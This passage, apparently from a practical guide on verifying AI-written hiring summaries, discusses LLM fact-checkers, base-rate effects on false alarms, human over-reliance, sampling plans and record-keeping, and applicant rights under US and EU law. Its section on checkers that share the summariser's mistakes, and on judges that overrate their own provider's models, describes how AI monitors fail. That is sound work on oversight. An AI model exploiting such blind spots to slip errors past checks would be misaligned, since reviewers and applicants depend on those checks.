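Changing the order of the documents in the prompt moved GPT-4o's accuracy by up to 7.8 percentage points. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend checking a summary against each document separately and keeping the highest score, which was almost as accurate as checking it against all of them at once. This method would suit a file with a résumé, an interview and a reference, but not claims that draw on more than one of them.

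### Results with current models

Newer models do better, and they sometimes find errors that people missed. Atasoy and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two older collections of news summaries, where the models matched the human labels 86% to 89% of the time. Two of the researchers reviewed the cases where both models disagreed with the label, and sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from one collection and 55 of 63 from the other. They could see the models' explanations, which may have swayed them. Nobody reviewed the cases where both models agreed with the label, so any error that both the models and the human labelers missed remained.

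In October 2026, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, compared OpenAI's gpt-6-sol with five decision models, which choose from a fixed list of verdicts and give a probability for each. One test used 2,675 answers and summaries written from source documents, of which 943 contained unsupported or contradictory content. Three checkers had almost the same balanced accuracy, about 82.6%, but made very different mistakes:

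| Checker | Bad texts missed | Sound texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% |
| jev | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% |

An employer who compared only the balanced accuracies would think these tools were interchangeable. Some of gpt-6-sol's false alarms may be real errors that the original annotators missed, as happened in Atasoy and colleagues' study. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt and asked for no explanation, so another prompt might change the balance between false alarms and missed errors.

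### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose a hospital has 500 claims to check and 15 of them (3%) are unsupported. Its checker catches 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Sound claims | about 24 | about 461 | 485 |
| Total | about 36 | about 464 | 500 |

Only a third of the flags are real errors. Although the checker rarely flags a sound claim, there are so many sound claims that the false alarms outnumber the errors. In general,

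precision of the flags = (r × p) ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p)),

where p is the share of claims that are unsupported, r is the share of those that the checker catches, and f is the share of sound claims that it wrongly flags. With the same checker, precision would be 14% if 1% of claims were unsupported and 64% if 10% were.

Results from a test set rarely carry over to an employer's files, because the share of flags that are right depends on how common bad summaries are. In the FaithBench comparison of bad and sound summaries, 92% of FaithJudge's flags were right, but about two-thirds of the summaries were bad. If only 3% had been bad, 16% of the flags would have been right at the same catch and false-alarm rates.

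The three checkers in Liu and colleagues' test would create very different amounts of work for the hospital. The figures below assume that the checkers' error rates for whole texts also hold for single claims, which nobody has tested.

| Checker | Flags to review | Real errors among them | Errors passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 26 | 10 | 5 |
| jev | 82 | 12 | 3 |
| gpt-6-sol | 154 | 14 | 1 |

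When a single wrong claim can lose someone a job, it may be worth reading 154 flagged claims to find 14 errors, since that is still less than a third of all the claims. But reviewers who see ten false alarms for every error may start to dismiss flags without reading them.

### Checkers that share the writer's mistakes

A second checker may miss the same three errors that the first one passed, because models tend to make the same mistakes. If its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would catch 80% of those errors and leave fewer than one on average.

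Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of statements and asked whether the first statement supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2,

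where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. The set includes many pairs on which people themselves disagreed, so agreement between models may be more reliable on clearer claims. Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained little of the overlap, however.

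Tan and colleagues found a more hopeful result. Of the questions on which one model repeated the same wrong answer, a larger model from another developer also repeated that error on only 9.6%. The result probably differs from Kohli's because Tan and colleagues tested recall, and models differ in which facts they can recall. Kohli tested whether one text supports another, which is much closer to a checker's job.

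A checker is especially likely to miss errors it would make itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models used as judges mark wrong answers as right when they share the mistake, and that they especially overrate models from their own provider. VeriFact is vulnerable to this because the same Llama model wrote the AI summaries, split them into claims and judged the claims. If the writer and the checker both misread "2021 to 2023" as two years, the hospital will see the claim marked as a pass.

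Using a different type of checker may not solve this. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a study of grading against a list of criteria, general-purpose models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Looking for contradictions between models has the same limit. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that an internally consistent shared error leaves no contradiction to find.

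A second model can still help a little if it is used selectively. Liu and colleagues let the strongest decision model judge most texts and sent only its least certain cases to another model, which raised balanced accuracy on the source-based test by 2 points. A majority vote of three models did worse than the best model alone. Choosing a checker from a different provider than the summariser is a sensible precaution, but a person who reads the source is likely to help more than another model would.

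### Using flags to order the work

In the hospital's example, one in three of the 36 flagged claims is wrong, compared with about one in 155 of the claims that passed. Reviewers should therefore start with the flagged claims, then check the passed claims that could decide the outcome, such as the one about the nurse's supervision. If time remains, they can check a random sample of the rest.

A checker's stated confidence is a weaker guide to which passes can be trusted. Across five types of error, gpt-6-sol was at least 90% confident in 88% of its decisions, and those decisions included 69% of its mistakes.

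The hospital should test the checker on its own files before trusting the claims it passes. Reviewers label the claims in a sample of summaries without seeing the checker's results, then compare their labels with those results. The sample has to include claims the checker passed, because reviewing only flagged claims would show how many were false alarms but not how many errors the checker missed.

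The sample also needs enough errors. If it contains 15 unsupported claims and the checker catches 12, the true catch rate could plausibly be between about 55% and 93%. The hospital can add errors on purpose, for example by changing a date or deleting "probably" from a referee's remark. These may be easier to catch than natural errors, so the hospital should report the two results separately. It should also repeat the test when the vendor changes the summariser or the checker.

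### Errors outside the comparison

A checker that compares a summary with the file can't detect false information in the file itself. It would pass a summary that repeats the nurse's claim to a master's degree the university never awarded. The checker could catch the false claim if it had the university's transcript, but someone would have to obtain that first.

Nor can a checker tell whether a rationale is faithful, which only a rerun of the screening model on an altered résumé can test.

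A checker that starts from the summary's claims also misses omissions, such as the nurse's four months as acting ward manager. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes a way to catch omissions in hospital summaries. Clinicians first list the key facts of each case, and several models then vote on whether the summary includes each one. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement with a panel of seven physicians was 0.81, and a single expert's was 0.67.

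That method automates the comparison, but people still have to read the file and write the list. A hospital could save time by writing one list of requirements for the vacancy and having a model search every file for the matching facts. But the model could miss the same facts that the summariser left out, such as the nurse's care-home post.

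## Who checks, how much, and at what cost

Employers often rely on a recruiter to check the software's output before rejecting anyone. That protects applicants only if the recruiter notices mistakes and acts on them, and the evidence on how well people do this is mixed.

### How far people follow the software

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 adults in the United States to screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each task, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so anyone who rejected that candidate had to choose two from one group and one from the other. Simulated AI recommendations favoured one group to varying degrees. The table gives the estimated results for high-status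 jobs, such as construction manager.

| Simulated recommendations | Favoured White candidates | Participants favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| No White candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the software was moderately biased, participants matched its bias almost exactly. When it recommended no White candidates for high-status jobs, even participants who rated its advice as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates than people who saw no advice.

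The candidates were equally good, so following the advice was an easy way to break a tie. The experiment shows that recommendations influence people, but it does not show how often they miss factual errors. The participants were not professional recruiters, although previous hiring experience made no clear difference.

Professionals were more sceptical in an experiment reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). In Italy and Germany, 1,411 HR and banking staff chose between pairs of applicants, either alone, with a "fair" AI, or with one that favoured men and Germans. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, though most would have earned more by always following the grades.

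Despite this scepticism, the staff followed the biased AI as readily as the fair one, even after the researchers had warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The biased AI's advice shifted their choices against women and Italians.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) studied a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters who searched the CV database themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than those from automatic matching. More deliberation led to fairer results. These recruiters were working from the CVs, but a recruiter who sees only a summary can deliberate for longer without learning what it left out.

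For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States, several of whom used AI summaries of job interviews with little checking. One said of the transcripts of those interviews that "it's very uncommon that someone will actually go and review them". Another moved candidates approved by an AI agent to the next stage "almost blindly" but still felt in control. These accounts come from volunteers, so they can't show how common the habit is.

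Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, found a similar problem when it examined employers' use of recruitment tools. A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who was trained to review every score but concentrated on candidates marked green and only glanced at those marked red before rejecting them. The candidates marked red got the least review, although a wrong summary does them the most harm.

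### Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

A written rationale could expose bad advice or make it more convincing. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared people's responses to AI advice with and without explanations. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 2026) gave logic questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test, to groups of 20 people. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (*Show me the evidence*, 2026) asked 208 people whether to use an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims or do more research.

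| Study | Right advice accepted, without → with explanation | Wrong advice rejected, without → with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 70% → 75% | 40% → 38% |
| Cohen and colleagues, logic questions | 63% → 89% | 28% → 48% |
| Warren and colleagues, two kinds of explanation | 73% → 71% and 76% | 64% → 68% and 61% |

For the logic questions, "rejected" means that the person also found the right answer. Explanations raised overall accuracy on these questions from 48.5% to 72.5%, compared with 60% for the AI alone. One likely reason is that participants had the question in front of them and could test each step of the argument against it. They still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

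In the other two studies, explanations did not significantly change how often people rejected wrong advice. Cohen and colleagues also found that explanations did not improve accuracy on visual puzzles. In one experiment, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37% to 50%. Adding an explanation left accuracy about the same but made people more confident.

A hiring rationale is verbal, so it may work more like the logic questions, provided the recruiter can see the résumé. But the AI got 40% of those questions wrong, a far higher error rate than most summaries have. A recruiter who has just read 50 accurate claims has less reason to check the next one carefully.

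Making reviewers write down their reasons may not solve this. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students had to justify accepting or rejecting an AI's suggestions about their writing. When they accepted flawed suggestions, their justifications sometimes repeated the AI's argument. A few students thought harder about how the suggestion fitted their text and still missed the flaw.

### Conditions for a useful review

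Reviewers need easy access to the source document. Warren and colleagues put two evidence documents in the same window as the AI's verdict, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people clicked them. Warren's participants had up to five minutes per claim, more than most recruiters would spend. Explanations reduced checking. Without one, 83% of participants opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% to 57% of those given one. An employer could therefore show the résumé beside the claims and hide the rationale until the reviewer has checked them.

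Recruiters also need a defined task, because "review this summary" doesn't specify what to look for. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. A hospital could tell reviewers to find the source passage for each claim about a mandatory requirement, label the claim, and search the file for evidence the summary left out.

Reviewers need enough time to check AI-written summaries and rationales against the source documents. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), people assessing pathology images shifted towards the AI's advice whether it was better or worse than their own assessment. The effect seemed stronger under time pressure.

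Finally, the reviewer must be able to change the outcome. In follow-up interviews, participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, calls human involvement weak evidence of safety unless people have the time, authority and information to correct the system.

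Authority to override recommendations can also make decisions worse. The same review cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who made more exceptions to job-test recommendations tended to get worse hires. One precaution is to require reviewers to cite the passage that justifies an override. Someone else can then check a reason like "the résumé lists four months as acting ward manager" against the résumé, which isn't possible with "seems like a good fit".

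The hospital can test its reviewers by planting errors in practice summaries. If they find 12 of 20, they catch roughly 60% of errors. A low correction rate in real files is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the summaries are good or that nobody is checking them.

### Reading the record before the summary

In a shopping experiment, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (*First Impressions*, 2026) had 278 people rate four products. Participants read a product description, then an AI summary and a set of customer reviews, in either order. The summary moved their opinion by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came first and 0.4 when it came second. The influence of the reviews was about the same in both positions.

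When the summary and the reviews conflicted, the reviews had more influence, so reading the source afterwards can correct a first impression. Participants tended to underestimate how much the summary had affected them. Negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones, especially when they came first, so an unfairly critical summary of an applicant would be a concern. The results may not transfer directly to hiring, because the researchers edited the summaries to be clearly positive or negative.

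Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer makes people less likely to switch to a conflicting one. In Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. This helps people keep correct views, but it also makes them less likely to correct wrong ones.

Reading the record before the summary is better for finding omissions. A reviewer who has already read about the nurse's care-home post is more likely to notice that the summary leaves it out. But the summary then saves no reading time. A hospital could use this order only for applicants near the cut-off, where an error is most likely to change the result.

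### The cost of checking 200 candidates

Suppose a reviewer takes 40 seconds to check a claim and six minutes to read a whole file. A hospital should replace these assumptions with its own timings.

| Method | Time per candidate | Time for 200 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Read every file, without a summary | 6 minutes | 20 hours |
| Check all 12 claims in each summary | 8 minutes | 27 hours |
| Check the three claims that bear most on the decision | 2 minutes | 7 hours |

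Checking everything would take seven hours longer than not using summaries at all. In general, checking claims is quicker than reading the file only if

number of claims < time to read the file ÷ time to check a claim = 360 ÷ 40 = 9.

The result is sensitive to these timings. If the model supplies good quotations and each check takes less than 30 seconds, checking all 12 claims is quicker than reading the file. Clinicians needed 2.4 minutes per label with VeriFact's longer hospital records, and at that rate checking even three claims per candidate would take 24 hours.

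Checking three claims per candidate saves about 13 hours compared with reading every file, but leaves 1,800 claims unchecked. If 2% of those are unsupported, reviewers will miss 36 errors. Some jobs need more than three checks. The hospital marked six of the nurse's claims as relevant, and checking six per candidate would take 13 hours.

The larger drawback is that omissions go unnoticed. Checking three claims would confirm the nurse's licence, master's degree and charge nurse dates but miss the omitted care-home post.

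One compromise is to check three claims for every candidate and read the full files of the 30 candidates just below the cut-off, which takes just under ten hours. This would still miss a candidate whose summary left out so much that their score fell far below the cut-off.

These figures may help explain why the recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed reported only marginal gains in efficiency, since any time saved depends on how much of the file people are willing to leave unread.

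### How many claims to sample

A hospital that can't check everything can use a random sample to estimate how often the tool makes errors. If a share p of claims is unsupported and the claims are independent, the chance of finding no errors in n claims is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which such a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n when p is small.

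The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a sample of 300 claims contains no errors, an error rate above 1% is therefore unlikely. Checking 300 claims at 40 seconds each takes three hours and 20 minutes. To make a rate above 0.5% equally unlikely, the sample must contain 600 claims with no errors.

Finding one error in 300 claims, rather than none, raises the upper bound on the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%. These bounds assume that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 60%, finding no errors in 300 claims rules out only error rates above about 1.7%.

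Claims from the same file are not independent, because one misread date can produce several wrong claims. A clean file therefore provides less evidence than the same number of claims from different files. A common correction is

effective number of claims = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of claims taken from each file and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same file. The table assumes a correlation of 0.2.

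| How the hospital selects 300 claims | Effective number of claims | Upper bound if all are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 12 from each of 25 files | 94 | 3.2% |
| 3 from each of 100 files | 214 | 1.4% |
| 1 from each of 300 files | 300 | 1.0% |

Checking one claim per file gives the most information but means opening more files. A vacancy with 200 applicants has too few files for a sample of 300, so the hospital would have to combine several vacancies that use the same model and prompt.

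Checking a sample of AI-written summaries and rationales can show how accurate the tool is, but it doesn't catch errors about applicants outside the sample. The law firm Burges Salmon, in its account of the ICO's draft guidance, says occasional spot checks are not enough for meaningful human involvement because some decisions go unchecked.

### Which files to sample

A low average error rate can hide a high rate for one type of document. Suppose 5% of claims come from scanned résumés and 10% of those claims are wrong. A random sample of 300 claims would include about 15 from scans, and there is a 21% chance that all 15 would be correct. If they were, the sample would rule out only error rates above about 18% for scans. This matters because scanned documents may be more common among some groups of applicants, as they were among the international graduates whose transcripts Cortex read.

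The hospital should therefore take separate samples from typed résumés, scans, interview transcripts and references. Ruling out a 1% error rate in each of the four would mean checking 1,200 claims in total, which would take about 13 hours. The hospital should also include enough applicants from different groups, such as people with foreign qualifications or career breaks. If it samples more from a small group, it has to weight the results by each group's real share when it calculates the overall error rate.

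Checkers should sample summaries of rejected candidates as well as shortlisted ones. Errors that favour an applicant help them onto the shortlist, while omissions of their strengths tend to get them rejected. A hospital that checked only the shortlist would find many of the exaggerations but miss most of the errors that kept someone from getting an interview.

The usual measures of success also fail to reveal wrongful rejections. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives a hiring example in which the outcomes are the time taken to hire and the later performance of the people hired.

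For rejected candidates, reviewers should read the whole file and look for facts missing from the summary that could have changed the result. If they find none in 100 randomly chosen files, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the share of rejected candidates' files with such an omission. At six minutes per file, the review takes ten hours. If reviewers do it before the rejections go out, the hospital can correct any mistakes they find.

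### When to stop and when to test again

The hospital should set its acceptable error rate before it sees the results. Suppose it chooses 1% for claims that bear on the decision and checks one such claim from each of 300 files.

| Unsupported claims found | What the sample shows | What the hospital does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The rate is probably below 1% | Keeps using the tool and continues sampling |
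| 1 to 6 | The rate could be above or below 1% | Reads the full file before rejecting anyone and draws a larger sample |
| 7 or more | The rate is probably above 1% | Stops using the tool |

If the true error rate were exactly 1%, the hospital would expect three errors in a sample of 300 claims and would find seven or more only about 3% of the time. Many acceptable tools will fall in the middle row, since even a tool with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of a clean sample. A sample of 1,000 claims can contain four errors and still rule out a rate above 1%, but it takes 11 hours to check. The hospital shouldn't keep drawing samples of 300 until one is clean, because even a poor tool will eventually pass by luck.

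Some errors should stop the tool even if they occur only once. If the software credits one applicant with another's licence, the same fault may have affected other files. If an omission causes a wrongful rejection, the hospital should also pause rejections and reread the files from that batch. It should also stop using the tool if errors are clearly more common for one group, even when the overall rate is below the limit.

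The test starts over after a model update because the old sample reflects a tool the hospital no longer uses. The models that Roy and colleagues tested differed widely in how many missing qualifications they detected, even with the same résumés and form. Roy and colleagues treat readiness as a property of the whole set-up, including its prompts, screening rules and permissions, and recommend small pilots for each type of job. A new prompt, a new form or a vacancy that attracts a different kind of file is therefore also a reason to retest.

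The vendor may update the model without the employer knowing, so a contract can require advance warning and a version number on every summary. The hospital can also rerun a fixed set of files every week and compare the new summaries with the old ones. Wording may vary between runs even without an update, but a change in dates, job titles or findings is a reason to draw a new sample. Claims that passed under the old version don't count towards the next 300.

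## Records, corrections and legal duties

A summary's version number is of little use unless the employer also keeps the summary. Running the model again may not reproduce it, because output varies between runs and vendors retire old models. If a nurse asks why a hospital rejected them six months earlier, the hospital needs the text the recruiter read.

| What to keep | Details | What it helps establish |
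|---|---|---|
| Source documents as received | Résumé, reference and interview recording, with arrival dates | Whether the nurse or the model left out a fact |
| Text sent to the model | The words software extracted from each file | Whether an error began when a file was converted |
| Generated text | Every profile, summary, score and rationale, before editing | What the recruiter read |
| Model and prompt | Version, full prompt, settings and date | Which other files the same fault may affect |
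| Checks | Each claim, its label, the passage consulted and who or what checked it | Whether anyone checked the claim that mattered |
| Human changes | Old and new wording, with name, time and reason | Who introduced or removed an error |
| Final reason | A note by the person who decided, written at the time | Whether a later explanation matches it |

When a document arrives, software can compute a hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the file changes. If the file later produces the same hash, nobody has altered it.

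The recruiter's reason for the final decision needs its own entry because the AI-written rationale may omit the factors that affected the model's score, and the recruiter may have decided on other grounds. A later reader would learn almost nothing from an entry like "Agreed with the AI."

How long to keep these records depends on the country and, in the US, the state. US federal rules generally require private employers to keep hiring records for one year, and California requires four. European data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. A hospital can set a deletion date based on the time limit for legal claims, suspend it if someone complains, and restrict who can open the files until they are deleted.

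### When someone finds an error

Suppose the hospital has rejected the nurse for having two years of supervision, and the nurse replies that the true figure is 45 months. The hospital should then:

1. Pause the rejection and, if possible, the appointment. Mark the claim as disputed so that nobody else relies on it.
2. Compare the claim with the source documents and, where one exists, a primary record.
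3. Correct every copy, including the applicant profile, the recruiter's notes and anything sent to another department or company. Keep the wrong version only in the restricted record, marked as superseded.
4. Discard the score and rationale that relied on the error, and generate or write new ones from the corrected file.
5. Decide again, using the same criteria as for the other candidates. Someone who hasn't seen the first recommendation should do this if possible.
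6. Tell the nurse what was wrong, what the hospital corrected and whether the result changed.
7. Find out what caused the error and look for it in other files.

Correcting only the summary would leave the old score in place, so the nurse would still rank below the cut-off. If the hospital has already filled the post, a new decision can't restore the lost opportunity, but the hospital can offer the nurse an interview for the next suitable vacancy.

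A search for similar errors should cover the files where the same cause could have produced them. If the model read "2021 to 2023" as exactly two years, the hospital should check the other résumés that give years without months. If 60 of 200 résumés do, checking them at two minutes each takes two hours. A random sample of 60 résumés would probably include only about 18 of those without months.

The hospital should contact everyone whose result the error could have changed, because applicants who never saw the wrong text had no reason to complain. Telling only the people who complained is quicker, and Thalamus did this when it decided against emailing all applicants about its grade errors.

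### Accuracy and disputes under US federal law

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a US law passed in 1970, covers more than credit. It also regulates companies that sell reports about people to employers, such as background-check firms. For a report used in hiring, the main duties are:

- The employer must tell the applicant that it may obtain a report and get written permission.
- The reporting company must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy".
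- Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must send them a copy and a description of their rights.
- After the rejection, the employer must send a second notice that names the reporting company and explains the right to dispute errors.
- If the applicant disputes something, the company normally has 30 days to investigate. It must correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it can't verify.

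The duty to be accurate can cover omissions. The federal appeals court for California and other western states treats a report as inaccurate if it is misleading enough that it is likely to harm the person it describes, even if every statement in it is true.

Applicants have the time between the two notices to prevent a mistake. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, describes this gap as a reasonable period, and the Act sets no number of days. Romero (2026), in *Worker sues TaskUs over alleged eight-minute background check axe*, reports on an applicant who says the company had made its decision before he knew it was coming. Romero (2026), in *Class action accuses HR-Revolution of inaccurate employee background reporting*, describes a woman whose report allegedly listed the same charges twice, and who had to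 leave her job the same day. Both accounts are allegations about background checks, not AI summaries. The FCRA doesn't require an employer to hold a job open during the 30-day investigation, so the job may be filled before the report is corrected.

Courts have also considered what counts as an investigation. The law firm Orrick (2025) describes a federal consumer agency's case against a credit reporting company. The court let the agency pursue claims that the company had failed to delete inaccurate or unverified information. It dismissed a claim that the company merely forwarded disputes to its data suppliers and adopted their answers, because the agency had not adequately alleged substantial injury. Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) reports that an Illinois court also refused to dismiss a consumer's claim that credit agencies had failed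 to properly reinvestigate an incorrect debt. These are early rulings about credit data, but a vendor that answered a disputed summary by running the same model again would have a weak case that it had investigated.

### Kistler v. Eightfold

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI* concerns whether any of these duties apply to AI reports on job candidates. Eightfold sells hiring software to large employers, including Microsoft and PayPal. Two unsuccessful applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold in a California state court on 20 January 2026.

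Outten & Golden and Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* alleges that Eightfold combines applications with outside data, such as social media profiles and online activity, and scores each applicant's "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5. It also alleges that employers often discard low-ranked applications before anyone reads them, and that applicants can't see or correct Eightfold's reports. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software allegedly labels people with terms such as "team player" and "introvert". The applicants argue that these reports are consumer reports, so Eightfold must comply with the FCRA and a similar California law.

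Eightfold denies this. It said that its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers", according to an article in the National Law Review, and Fisher Phillips reports that the company denies scraping social media. In April Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that it makes software that employers use internally and is not a consumer reporting agency.

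The Act defines such an agency as a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to third parties. Much therefore depends on whether Eightfold supplies a report or the employer produces one with Eightfold's tool. The source of the data also matters. The complaint relies on a 2024 circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the Act. Under the circular, a company could count as assembling or evaluating information if it used data from sources other than the employer receiving its scores, including its other customers. The Bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025 along with dozens of other guidance documents, so it now carries little weight as official policy, though a court could still accept its reasoning.

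Whether a tool's output counts as a consumer report may also depend on its content. *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026), by the law firm Fox Rothschild, argues that the case for treating it as one gets stronger as the tool moves from organising facts to making subjective assessments. On that view, a profile listing the nurse's job titles and dates is less likely to qualify than a rationale that calls the nurse unready to lead a ward. But either could leave out the care-home post, so this distinction wouldn't be a very good guide to the risk of error.

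TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), an opinion article, argues that the suit stretches decades-old consumer reporting laws and that legislators should settle the matter. The applicants reply that Congress wrote a broad definition with no exception for AI, and they cite evidence that Congress was already worried in 1970 about computers ruining people's reputations. Their argument about the law's purpose is strong, but a court still has to decide whether Eightfold fits the definition.

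The financial stakes are high because the applicants don't have to prove discrimination. The National Law Review article gives damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so a class of one million people with one such violation each could claim at least $100 million. The case has since moved to federal court, where people suing under the FCRA must allege a concrete harm, according to the employment law firm Littler, so a missing notice may not be enough by itself.

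Eightfold filed its reply in support of dismissal in July (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still treated the question as open on 1 October, and no ruling on the motion has come to light since. A ruling against Eightfold at this stage would mean only that the applicants had made a plausible claim, and would not establish where Eightfold gets its data or whether any report was wrong.

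Even if the applicants ultimately win, gaps would remain. A hospital that runs its own model on its own applicants' files isn't supplying reports to a third party, so the FCRA probably wouldn't cover its summaries. The Act also lets reporting companies withhold "risk scores or predictors" when people ask to see their files, and Eightfold could argue that a 0-to-5 score is one. The employer would still have to give an applicant a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it.

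### California's rules and Mobley v. Workday

California's employment regulations have covered automated decisions since October 2025. They apply to software that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one, so they can cover a tool that only summarises or scores. Employers must keep applications, selection criteria and "automated-decision system data" for four years. That term covers the system's inputs, its results, and data used to customise it for the employer. The regulations prohibit discrimination but contain no general requirement that a summary be accurate.

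The state's privacy law goes further on correction by giving job applicants the right to see and correct personal information held by the businesses it covers. It covers mostly large companies and excludes many hospitals because they are non-profit. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use automated technology to make hiring decisions without adequate human involvement must also explain the technology's logic and outcome on request. Human involvement is adequate only if the reviewer can interpret the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information and change the decision. Colorado's replacement for its own AI law also introduces notice and disclosure duties on the same date, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026).

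*Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known American case on AI hiring, is about discrimination, not false summaries. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's screening tools disadvantage applicants because of race, age and disability. In June 2026 a federal judge let claims under California's discrimination law proceed, partly because Workday allegedly develops and runs the tools from California (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* that a class-action hearing is scheduled for March 2027. The case could make vendors liable for biased screening, but a win for the plaintiffs wouldn't create a right to have a wrong summary corrected.

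### Data protection in the European Union and Britain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies regardless of who wrote the summary or whether anyone sold it. If a hospital holds an AI-generated summary of an applicant, that summary is personal data. Article 5 requires the hospital to keep it accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. Article 15 gives the applicant a right to a copy, normally within a month.

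Article 16 gives the nurse a right to correct false data and complete incomplete data, if necessary by adding a statement. The nurse could therefore ask the hospital to change a wrong date and add the care-home post. Article 18 lets the nurse demand that the hospital stop using disputed data for most purposes while it checks them. Article 19 requires the hospital to pass corrections on to anyone who received the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

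These rights are harder to apply to opinions. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about a professional exam, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data. Candidates can't use the right to correction to improve their answers afterwards, but the court said comments could be inaccurate if they failed to record the examiner's actual evaluation. A nurse could argue that a rationale is likewise inaccurate if it misstates why the model gave a low score. This argument would extend the ruling from a person's judgement to a model's, and a court might not accept it.

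Article 22 of the GDPR gives extra protection against significant decisions made solely by automated means. Where the regulation permits such decisions, the applicant can generally ask for human intervention and contest the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. Article 22 may therefore still apply to a hospital whose recruiter routinely approves the software's recommendations.

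In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the court explained what applicants can learn about such decisions. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Sending a complex formula is not enough. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result may be enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

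The EU's AI Act classes systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk and adds duties for them. Providers must design these systems to be appropriately accurate, keep logs automatically and allow human oversight. Employers must assign competent people to oversee the systems, tell applicants about their use and keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027. The GDPR already applies.

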